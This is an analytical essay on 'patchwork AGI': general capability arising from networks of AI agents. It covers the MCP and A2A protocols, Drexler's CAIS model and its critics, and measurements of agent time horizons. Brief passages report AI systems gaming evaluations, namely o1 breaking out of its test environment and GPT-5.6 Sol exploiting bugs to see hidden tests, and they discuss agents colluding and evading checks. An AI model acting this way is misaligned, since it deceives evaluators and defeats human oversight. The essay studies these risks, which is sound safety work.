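# Patchwork AGI: general capability from networks of AI agents, and how to make it safe

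## What patchwork AGI means

Patchwork AGI is the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will first exist as a network of AI agents. AGI is an AI system that can do the range of tasks people routinely do. Most discussion of AGI is about a single model, from one company, reaching this level. In a patchwork AGI, each agent would be good at some tasks and poor at others, but by passing work to one another, the agents could together do the full range, which none could do alone.

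Five Google DeepMind researchers put forward the hypothesis under the name "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), published in December. Their safety concern is that a general capability arising from interactions between models might go unnoticed, because developers train and test models one at a time and no single developer would be responsible for it.

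The paper's example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. It sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. The paper stipulates that none of the four could have produced the report alone.

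The network in this example is still far from general, because financial analysis is only one capability. The four agents also differ largely in their tools. With a search engine, a document parser and a code interpreter, agent A may well write the report alone. For the hypothesis to hold, the agents' skills must really differ, or there must be some reason, such as cost or restricted access to data, why nobody gives one agent everything. This must be true in many areas, because Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by whether it routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough different areas of thought to count as general.

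### Agents, systems and the bar for AGI

An agent is an AI model that repeatedly plans a step, uses a tool and reads the result, which informs the next step. A sub-AGI agent is capable in some areas but not general by itself. Two agents that run on the same model can have different strengths because developers add scaffolding to each, the instructions and control code that guide the model through a particular kind of work. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, scaffolding that helps in one domain can hurt in others, so agents become specialized even when nobody trained them to be.

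Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. They propose testing systems on ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing the scores with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. They explicitly exclude the combined expertise of all such adults, and describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

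A network of a thousand specialists is a natural candidate for economy-level AI, since one member can know tax law and another protein chemistry, but it might still fall short of human-level AI. Agents can make up for each other's weaknesses only if they don't all share them. In the 2025 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Adding more agents with the same weakness does not fix it, though a shared database might.

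Single-system AGI, which some authors call monolithic AGI, is general capability in one model or agent. The boundary between such a system and a network is blurry. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools and modules, and note that modern systems may also call other AI systems. By that rule, a product in which one agent directs twenty helpers counts as one system. They concede that a model's intelligence then depends on what its developers built around it.

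Tomašev and colleagues get around the problem in a practical way by setting aside networks that a developer assembles on purpose, because that developer can test the result and build in safeguards. They worry about generality that emerges unplanned among agents from many sources. So the useful question about any given network is whether somebody can test the whole of it.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo similarly distinguishes between a single AGI whose modules learned together, a web of interlinked AI services (which Eric Drexler had proposed as Comprehensive AI Services), and a collective whose members are each generally intelligent already. Patchwork AGI closely resembles the web of services. It differs from the collective, whose generality comes from its individual members, even though they may achieve far more together than one of them could alone.

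### How agents find tools and each other

Agents need to communicate to pool their capabilities, and two open standards now handle most of that communication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects an agent to other agents.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the application that runs the model. A server is a program that offers tools, such as a database or a weather service. A client is a connector inside the host that talks to exactly one server. In the standard exchange, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The model reads the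 descriptions and picks a tool. The client then sends a call with the tool's name and inputs, such as `get_weather` with the location "New York". The server returns the temperature, or an error message that the model can use to correct itself and try again. If the server needs something more, such as a username, it returns a request for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

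A2A handles a looser relationship. Ghumare (2026) explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that an agent publishes an "agent card" at a fixed web address, listing its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent may answer a simple request immediately. For anything longer, it opens a task, which has an identification number and moves through states such as submitted, working, input required, completed and failed. The task's product, such as a document or a table, is called an artifact. The table below gives the main messages, with A2A's operations as the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines them.

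| Message | Protocol | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `server/discover` | MCP | Gets the protocol versions and features that a server supports (optional) |
| `tools/list` | MCP | Gets the available tools, with descriptions and required inputs |
| `tools/call` | MCP | Runs one tool and returns its result or an error |
| Get Agent Card | A2A | Gets an agent's description of its skills and access rules |
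| Send Message | A2A | Starts or continues work; returns a direct answer or a task |
| Get Task | A2A | Checks a task's state and collects its output |
| List Tasks | A2A | Finds the tasks that the requesting agent may see |
| Subscribe to Task | A2A | Opens a stream of updates on a running task |
| Cancel Task | A2A | Requests a stop, which may not succeed |

In the financial example, agent A would read agent C's card, send it the filings over A2A and receive a task number. Agent C would run its document parser over MCP. Agent A would see the task's status change from "working" to "completed" and then receive a table of figures. It would not see which model agent C runs on, what tools it used or how it planned the job, because A2A is designed to keep those details hidden. MCP's privacy rule similarly gives a server only the information it needs and prevents it from seeing the full conversation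 or looking into other servers. These rules are sensible for business partners, but they also mean that no participant in a large network sees much of what is going on.

Both standards are in wide use. In July, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation took in A2A that August alongside MCP. Celia, the built-in assistant on Huawei's phones, uses A2A to hand long jobs to agents inside apps.

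Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may drive general capability as much as the agents' skills do. That claim seems strong. The protocols carry requests, but they do not split a problem sensibly or detect that agent C misread a balance sheet. An agent card is its publisher's own description of what the agent can do, and the cryptographic signature that A2A added in March 2026 verifies identity, not competence. The standards make it possible to build a patchwork, but how well it would work depends on the orchestration.

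### Firms and markets

Tomašev and colleagues describe two forms that a collective of agents could take. One is a group agent, a collective that acts as if it had goals and beliefs of its own. They take this idea from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A company is a familiar example, since it signs contracts and follows a strategy, and its aims can differ from those of everyone who works there. The other form is a market, where each participant follows its own incentives and prices coordinate their behavior.

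Either a firm or a market could produce the financial report. In the firm version, one operator runs all four agents, and agent A has the goal while the others work toward it. In the market version, agent A offers to pay for the parsing of forty filings, several parsing agents quote a price, and the cheapest adequate one gets the job without being told what the report is for. If search agents are busy, their price goes up, and agent A waits or uses fewer sources without any agent having to explain the shortage.

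Group agents and markets pose different safety problems. A group agent has something like an objective, which an overseer can examine and perhaps change, and there is often an obvious place to intervene. A market has no objective to align, so an overseer has to work on its rules and incentives. Ngo expected a collective to be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal ability because its members' goals would conflict, but warned that competition among members could still lead the collective to behave dangerously. Mixtures of the two are also likely. Tomašev and colleagues imagine fully automated firms trading with one another in a wider agent economy, where AI agents buy, sell and delegate work among themselves.

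It is unclear how much central direction a patchwork AGI would need. If the agents in a network already have the right skills, adding a better orchestrator could make the network generally capable quite suddenly. Or the network could accumulate skills slowly without any orchestrator, as agents learn to borrow or buy the skills they lack.

### When people are part of the network

A real network of agents would probably include people, which is a problem for the definition. If the agents can pass any problem they can't solve to a human expert, the network can do anything people can do. An ordinary company whose staff use chatbots would then qualify as patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues admit that human participation arguably "trivializes the notion of patchwork AGI".

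The proposed remedy is to look at how much the people do and who is in charge. If the agents set the objectives and do the coordinating, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work, the network is still a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". A network that pays a courier to deliver a parcel would count, but a law firm that gives its research to agents would not, because the partners decide what the research is for.

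The test is reasonable, but it fits poorly with another passage in the same paper, which describes AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which the main human role is orchestration and verification. Orchestration is a form of coordination, and under the weaker definition the agents must do the coordinating. An economy of that kind might therefore be enormously capable and still fail the paper's own test. Whether a network counts as AGI also depends on the standard chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical abilities out of their definition altogether, so hiring people for physical work would not disqualify a network by their standard.

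### Three claims to keep apart

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that networks of limited agents can be general, that they will be general before any single system is, and that networks of agents need their own safeguards.

The claim that networks can be general relies heavily on a comparison with human organisations, in which specialists together do what none could do alone. But as Ngo observes, each human is already generally intelligent. An accountant who receives a nonsensical figure from the sales department can notice the problem and ask about it. The success of firms therefore does not show that members without general intelligence can form a generally intelligent group.

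It is easy to move from arguing that networks are the better design to predicting that they will prevail. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, derive mathematically that a system which routes each task to a specialist needs far fewer training examples than one model that learns everything at once. The derivation assumes that tasks divide cleanly and that the router makes almost no mistakes. Even if both assumptions hold, the result concerns only how efficiently a system learns, and a less efficient design can still arrive first if developers put more money into it. Liao and colleagues nonetheless present networks of agents as the "inevitable successor" to scaling single models. *Holos* (2026), which describes a system for connecting agents across the web, makes a similar but weaker claim, moving from the attractions of collective intelligence to the suggestion that AGI may appear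 as a property of a large ecosystem. Tomašev and colleagues are more careful, writing that AGI may initially emerge this way and that the possibility deserves preparation.

The case for separate safeguards holds whether AGI first arrives as a network or as a single system. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on governing economies of autonomous agents, argues that even a single AGI system will interact with lesser agents, institutions and people, which requires controls beyond those on each agent's own behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues likewise note that agents well short of AGI could collude or fail to coordinate, and they intend their four layers of protection (market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation) to help with those problems too. If a single general model appeared tomorrow, the prediction that networks come first would be wrong,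 but the safeguards would still be needed. The need could well grow, since people would soon run many copies of that model and let them work together.

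## Drexler's model of general intelligence as a set of AI services

The idea that a collection of limited systems could together have general capabilities is older than today's AI agents. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) under the name Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He had circulated the material as shared documents since 2016, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the collection as a report of about 200 pages.

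Much of the writing on AI risk at that time, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), was about a single agent that improves itself until it far surpasses people and then pursues a goal across the whole world. Drexler thought this picture was based too closely on human minds. He preferred to ask what AI systems do for their users and how developers come to build them.

### From automated research to general capability

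A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service more strictly as something that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a page qualifies, even if doing it very well requires deep knowledge of history and engineering.

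Drexler's argument starts with AI research, which consists of tasks such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and testing the results. None of these tasks requires a worker who can do all the others. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, and each one it automates speeds up the development of further AI systems. By 2017, researchers had begun to automate the search for better network designs using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. Drexler expected such searches to depend on human insight for some time, but thought that even narrow automation would let people test their ideas much faster.

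The result is a feedback loop in which better AI helps produce better AI, without any system in the loop having to modify itself. One service can propose a design, another can train it and a third can look for faults, much as separate research groups build on each other's work.

The set as a whole is general because it includes services that develop new services. No collection will contain a ready-made system for every task, but a client can ask for a new one. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will need intensive care. Development services would interpret the request, ask the doctors for clarification, build and test a model, and monitor it in use. The collection would then have a new capability, although no single service had become general. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and says that the "comprehensive" in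 CAIS is effectively the "general" in AGI.

Drexler's model includes agents as products, such as an agent that drives a car for a client who wants one. He denies only that AI development depends on a general agent. He thinks requiring one would make development harder, because a single autonomous system would need all the skills of a research field, with no obvious gain for users.

### Keeping learning apart from use

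People learn and work with the same brain, often at the same time. AI developers can separate learning from work by training a system, then releasing a fixed version that need not learn anything more. Drexler compares this to an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or an illness, but whom we would still call intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, at least for AGI, since their definition includes storing new memories. Lacking that ability matters less in Drexler's model, because developers can collect the system's experience and use it to train the next version.

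His main example is a fleet of self-driving cars. If N cars pool their data, the fleet gathers the same experience as one car in 1/N of the time. A hazard that a lone car meets once a year will turn up about every nine hours in a fleet of a thousand. The developer uses a separate system, which does not drive, to train a new version on the pooled data, then tests that version and sends it to every car. The cars do not rewrite their own software.

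This separation matters for safety because a test before release is informative only if the system changes little afterwards. Shah objected that the systems to worry about are those that learn or plan while in use, for example with the help of an external memory. That objection is stronger now, because an agent that keeps notes during a long task can change its behaviour a great deal while its underlying model stays fixed.

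### The safety case and its limits

Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals would give an AI system reason to protect itself and acquire resources, since both would help it succeed. Drexler replied that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system's task ends once it has translated the sentence, and acquiring more resources would not help it do that. He also argued that stronger optimisation should make such a system safer, because training that rewards speed and efficiency discourages any computation that does not serve the task.

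He also expected services to check one another. One system could propose a bridge design while others, built by different teams, competed to find its flaws. Developers could limit what each service knows, reset its memory between jobs and watch the messages between services, even if they did not understand the computation inside them. Once services could do everything people wanted from AGI, there would be little reason to build a self-improving agent.

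Drexler thought a world of AI services could still be dangerous. He saw no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent. He expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, and thought services would make them easier to build. In his example, a reinforcement-learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. He also warned that interacting services might behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and called for more study of when this happens.

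Scott Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that services could be safer and easier to control, but warned that malicious people might misuse them. Drexler's report also lists bad actors among its main risks, and in 2023 he wrote that he expected misaligned humans to be the dominant threat.

### Why tools tend to become agents

A tool AI gives people information and lets them act on it, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Some writers had proposed that all advanced AI be limited to tool AI. The discussion of Shah's summary soon turned to the argument against this proposal, which Gwern Branwen makes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

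Part of the case is economic. If a person's approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. In general, if people account for a share *h* of the time, automating the rest can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/*h*. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

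Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. Since it can always decline to act, it should never do worse than a tool. This proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, which is a strong assumption where mistakes are rare and serious.

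The argument is strong against a rule that AI may only advise, but much weaker against Drexler, whose services include agents. As Shah pointed out in the discussion, a factory robot acts on the world and is still a service. Gwern compares an agent with a tool, but the relevant comparison for CAIS is between one agent with unlimited scope and many agents with limited jobs. Drexler also did not want a person involved in every decision. He thought basic AI research could run with little supervision, and that competition would push armies and traders to give machines control of split-second decisions. He expected people to keep the strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and there is time to consider advice.

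That last expectation is the most open to challenge. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends or on the way another carries it out. The firm then has no reason to keep the executive, and may merge its narrow systems into one that makes all the decisions, with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler, who had discussed the report with Ngo, agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. They disagree about how strongly competition pushes firms in that direction, and Drexler's case depends largely on senior people choosing to keep their authority.

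### Whether integrated systems would win

Ngo accepted much of the model. He thought AI services would probably replace people in most intellectual jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

The second half of the dilemma depends on how well tasks divide. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it. He could not see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so a large set of services might duplicate one another's abilities, and merging them would be more efficient. Somebody or something must also assign the work. A service that combines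 others to perform any task would need to understand the world broadly and plan far ahead, which makes it look rather like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this service into bounded services as well, but then its job would also have to divide cleanly.

Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. Engineers once built image recognition and language processing systems from separately designed stages, but networks that learned the whole path from input to output later overtook those systems. Shah expected the same pattern for AI services, which would come first because they need less computing power and later be replaced by integrated systems.

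Drexler answered Shah by email that the supposed efficiency of integrated agents is an "illusion of simplicity". An agent that can do everything must contain the equivalent of all the services and some way to coordinate them, and treating this machinery as a single agent does not make it simpler. This is true but not decisive, because if training produces the machinery automatically, developers do not have to design it, and its complexity makes their work much less difficult than Drexler's argument requires.

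Shah also drew a distinction that has held up well, between whether a system is modular and whether it pursues long-term goals. A single opaque network could still do only the bounded jobs that people give it. Drexler could therefore be right about much of advanced AI's behaviour even if he is wrong about its architecture.

The other major dispute was about timing. Drexler hoped that responsible actors would have a period of "unopposed preparation", in which they could use superhuman services to build strong defences before dangerous agents appeared. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why there would be such a period if somebody could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah replied that Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system towards one long-term goal. That reply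 does not resolve Dai's worry, since a system can be dangerous without meeting Drexler's definition. Dai also feared that the services most important for safety would be developed late because they would depend on many others.

Developers now build agents much as Dai described, by letting a model plan and use tools in a loop. The step from a capable model to a working agent has turned out to be short, which leaves little time to prepare before there are agents that could oppose the preparation.

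### What language models changed

Drexler returned to the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He judged that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined a specialised system for each service, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a general model to a narrow job with a little extra training or just a suitable prompt.

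Drexler conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that putting broad abilities into one system is too complicated, though he did not think they had refuted it. He also conceded that they made general agents look easier to build than he had believed, and he now thought their development likely. A model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent. But models had learned about the world mostly from text, without the long trial and error in open-ended environments that had worried him. They could also predict what people would approve of, an ability he had hoped to use to check other systems' plans.

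As of late 2026, Drexler's forecast about research automation looks the best of the set. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of the research. Progress still comes from developers training and releasing successive models, not from a single program rewriting itself. However, general models do most of this work, whereas Drexler expected a varied collection of specialised research tools.

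His forecast about agents is harder to judge. Companies have put enormous effort into building them, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, says this is because customers want them. Most of those customers want a particular job done, such as repairing a program or completing an analysis, so the agents they pay for are still services in Drexler's sense. He never predicted that nobody would want agents of that kind.

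But a bounded job does not guarantee bounded behaviour. The same companion page describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. On Drexler's account, training for a narrow task should have discouraged this. Donald Hobson had objected in the 2019 discussion that breaking out is easy because the box is full of holes, and that nobody knows how to tell a system what counts as a hole. The o1 case supports Hobson. Breaking out was useful for the task, so there is no need to assume that the model had long-term ambitions.

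The hope that services would check one another has also weakened. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that most important AI systems are now modified versions of a few base models, so a flaw in one base model can spread through the economy. A critic built from the same base model as the system it examines may well miss the same errors. The post suggests that central development roughly makes up for this, because a few base models are easier to control than thousands of unrelated systems. That seems optimistic, because central control helps developers correct known flaws, while independent critics were meant to find the flaws nobody had noticed.

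Drexler's expectation about generalist systems fared worst. In 2019, he asked what it would mean to train a system with truly general capabilities from end to end. He found it implausible that reinforcement learning on a single system could be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. He was right that reinforcement learning alone would not do it, but developers instead trained one network to predict text on almost every subject and refined it afterwards. The strongest systems in most kinds of intellectual work are now general models, as Ngo and Shah would have expected. These models also use tools and other models, so the products built around them still combine parts in the way Drexler described.

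The patchwork hypothesis shares Drexler's idea that a collection of AI systems can be general even when its members are not. Drexler could argue that putting such a wide range of skills into one system would be impractical, but anyone arguing for networks today needs a different reason why the individual agents would stay limited.

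## The argument that general capability appears in a network first

Tomašev and colleagues rest their case for networks on the patchiness of AI skills. When they wrote in 2025, a model could solve a problem at PhD level and then make an embarrassing mistake on a much easier one. Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents with different strengths could cover for one another. Together they would get around the limits of any single design, such as how much text a model can take in at once or which data its developers used for training. The argument has four premises:

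1. Every single agent has serious gaps in its skills.
2. The gaps differ from agent to agent, so for each part of most tasks there is an agent that does it well.
3. Agents can split most tasks into parts and send each part to a suitable agent.
4. Connecting agents costs little.

If all four hold, a network can do more than any of its members. But it will become general first only if developers also fill the gaps in their best agents more slowly than networks learn to work around them. This extra premise is the weakest part of the argument, and events since 2025 have mostly counted against it.

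The cost of connecting agents also affects how soon general capability appears. Tomašev and colleagues compare agents with electricity and information technology, which brought firms little benefit until they reorganised around them. If putting agents to work stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general capability will come later. The researchers expect that the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it if common standards bring the cost of connection close to zero.

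### How a network would do a job

Suppose a small company makes a medical thermometer and wants to sell it in Japan. It gives the job to an orchestrator, which starts by splitting it into tasks: finding out which rules apply, analysing the accuracy tests, translating the manual, redesigning the label and filling in the application. The order matters because the rules determine which warnings the label and the manual must carry.

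The next stage is discovery, in which the orchestrator searches a registry or reads agents' published descriptions and finds three agents that offer medical translation into Japanese. In routing, it chooses among them by price, past record or a short trial. In the handoff, it sends the translator the manual and, if it has planned well, the rules on warnings. In assembly, the last stage, it combines the results and checks that the manual and the label carry the same warnings.

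Agents could also do the same job without an orchestrator. The company's own agent might start on the application, get stuck on a question about accuracy and buy an analysis from another agent. If that agent can't interpret one of the test methods, it pays a third. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this requires agents to be able to find one another and the tools they need. Each agent must also detect when it needs help. A translation agent that can't handle medical terms but fails to detect this won't buy advice on them, and nobody in the chain is responsible for comparing the manual with the label.

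### What handoffs cost

Whether the thermometer company should use one agent or five depends on how often errors occur when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the job needs all five steps to succeed, and the steps succeed or fail independently. A generalist that gets each step right with probability 0.90 completes the job with probability 0.90⁵, or 0.59. Specialists that succeed at each step with probability 0.98 would complete it with probability 0.90 if every handoff worked. But there are five handoffs, because each result must reach the next agent, or the one that assembles the application, complete and correctly understood.

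| Who does the work | Chance per step | Chance per handoff | Chance for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 0.90 | no handoffs | 0.59 |
| Five specialists | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Five specialists | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Five specialists | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

If *h* is the chance that a handoff succeeds, the specialists do better than the generalist when (0.98 × *h*)⁵ is greater than 0.90⁵. The exponents cancel, so *h* must exceed 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, however many steps the job has. If the generalist's success rate per step rose to 0.97, *h* would have to exceed about 0.99.

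Real generalists are better at some steps than others, which changes the result. A generalist might succeed with probability 0.98 at each of four steps but only 0.50 at translation. Alone, it completes the job 46% of the time. If it sends out just the translation, and the handoff in each direction succeeds with probability 0.90, it completes the job 73% of the time, compared with 53% for five specialists with equally poor handoffs. On these numbers, the job is most likely to succeed when a generalist does most of the steps itself and gets help with its worst one.

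If the agents check their work, notice every failure and can retry once, the generalist's chance of success rises to 0.95. The specialists with 0.90 handoffs also reach 0.95 if they can repeat both steps and handoffs. Real errors will be harder to spot than this assumes. They will also be less independent, since one misread rule can spoil both the label and the manual.

In most of these cases, the team is only more reliable at a job the generalist can already do. A patchwork AGI has to solve tasks that no member can solve alone, so those tasks must include steps where even the best generalist nearly always fails but another agent succeeds.

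### Why the change could be sudden

A network might contain all the skills it needs and still be bad at using them. Suppose a job has ten steps, and the specialist for each step succeeds with probability 0.98. If the orchestrator has an 80% chance at each step of picking the right agent and passing the work on properly, the network completes 9% of such jobs. If a new orchestrator raises that chance to 95%, the network completes 49% with the same specialists.

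A better orchestrator helps with every kind of job the network takes on, not only those that include a particular task such as translation. It could therefore take the network past the threshold for general capability in many fields at once. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a person might introduce such an orchestrator, or that it might arrive through a more automated route. Either way, developers would have no new model to test.

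A network can do a task only if its agents already have the necessary skills, because routing cannot help with a step that every agent fails. Ngo's objection to Drexler also applies here. An orchestrator that can split up a legal dispute and a biology experiment equally well, and recognise bad work in both, may be close to general itself. The sudden jump in capability would then come from a better single agent.

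### A mathematical argument for networks

Liao and colleagues prove that specialists need less training data than a single model. They treat the world as a set of *K* separate tasks, each with its own rule for turning inputs into answers. The possible inputs fill a space with many dimensions, *D*, but the inputs for any one task lie on a surface with far fewer, *d*, like a sheet of paper in a room.

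They first derive what they call the "Average Trap". A single model has one setting of its parameters, θ, which must serve all the tasks. If the best setting for translation is different from the best setting for chess, the model has to compromise and will be worse than a specialist at both. The extra error is approximately

½ Σ α_k (θ − θ_k)ᵀ H_k (θ − θ_k)

where α_k is how common task *k* is, θ_k is the best setting for that task, and H_k describes how quickly errors grow as the model moves away from it.

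This assumes that no other setting near the best one for a task is equally good. Large neural networks usually have a vast number of equally good settings, and some may suit both chess and translation, because the input can show which task it is. In the next step of their argument, Liao and colleagues assume a model large enough to fit all of its training data. Such a model doesn't have to do worse on one task to do better on another, at least on that data. They reply in an appendix that the result still holds as long as the tasks pull the parameters in conflicting directions. Such conflict can slow training, but it doesn't show that the finished model must be worse.

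The main result is that a single model needs a number of examples proportional to ε⁻ᴰ to reduce the error to ε, while a network with a perfect router needs a number proportional to *K*ᵈε⁻ᵈ. For example, with five tasks (*K* = 5) of two dimensions each (d = 2), a ten-dimensional space (D = 10) and a target error of 0.1, the single model needs ten billion examples and the network needs 2,500, ignoring constants.

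Nearly all of this difference comes from the information each side is given at the start. Each specialist learns only on its own surface, and the router sends it the right inputs. The single model is given no information about the structure of the tasks and has to learn the answer everywhere in the ten-dimensional space, even though the paper defines the data as lying only on the surfaces. A very simple single system that copies the answer from the most similar training example would still usually pick an example on the right surface. Apart from noise and places where surfaces meet, it would need roughly as few examples as the specialists. The comparison therefore begs the question by giving the task structure only to the network.

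Adding specialists to a network narrows each agent's job, but it also gives the router, which chooses an agent for each task, more ways to choose wrongly. For a router that is itself a neural network, the bound on the error rate grows with the square root of the number of agents. At some point, adding another specialist makes the system worse. Liao and colleagues suggest that routers could get practically unlimited training data by trying things out in the world, though a single model could learn from the same experience.

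The proof is then extended from simple routing to chains of agents that build on one another's results. The total error in a chain depends on a factor that adds up how much a mistake by each agent changes the final answer. By the theorem, networks perform better with enough data as long as this factor is finite. It is always finite in a finite network without loops where each agent's output responds smoothly to its input, so the condition rules out almost nothing. But the factor can still be enormous, and the amount of data needed to compensate may be too. The resulting advice to put a checking step after a long chain, before accumulated errors reach an important decision, is sound.

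Liao and colleagues themselves discuss the biggest problem for the conclusion. Many language models already use a mixture of experts, in which a single model sends each input to a few of its internal sub-networks. In Liao and colleagues' theory, this design belongs to the same class as a routed network of agents. The result therefore supports dividing up the work, which developers can do inside one model. They answer that agents can also use tools, reason in many steps and form more complex chains. But a single agent working in a loop can also use tools and reason in many steps, and it can write its own plan for a more complex chain.

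### How general single agents are in late 2026

To show how limited single agents were, Tomašev and colleagues cited their time horizons, which for most models were below three hours on software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled professionals on tasks mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then estimates an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows why a three-hour horizon is not a strict limit. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

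The three-hour figure was soon out of date. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated by exploiting bugs to see hidden tests or by finding the source code that gave the expected answer, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

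METR's researchers released new measurements in November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind these figures are estimates.

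What a longer time horizon means also depends on where the increase starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The rise from three hours to a week is beyond that easy range, so the similar difficulty of short tasks can't explain it.

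Single models have also become broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one model achieved state-of-the-art results in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. Under the patchwork argument, these skills would be spread across different agents.

Single models still fall short on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly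 below it.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Performance inside AI companies also looks much less impressive than METR's headline figure of a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real work tasks at which their models succeed 80% of the time, and arrives at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. These numbers are not directly comparable with the working week, which is for a 50% success rate. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas much office work depends on knowing a project's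 history. But the gap is too large to treat the working week as a description of ordinary jobs.

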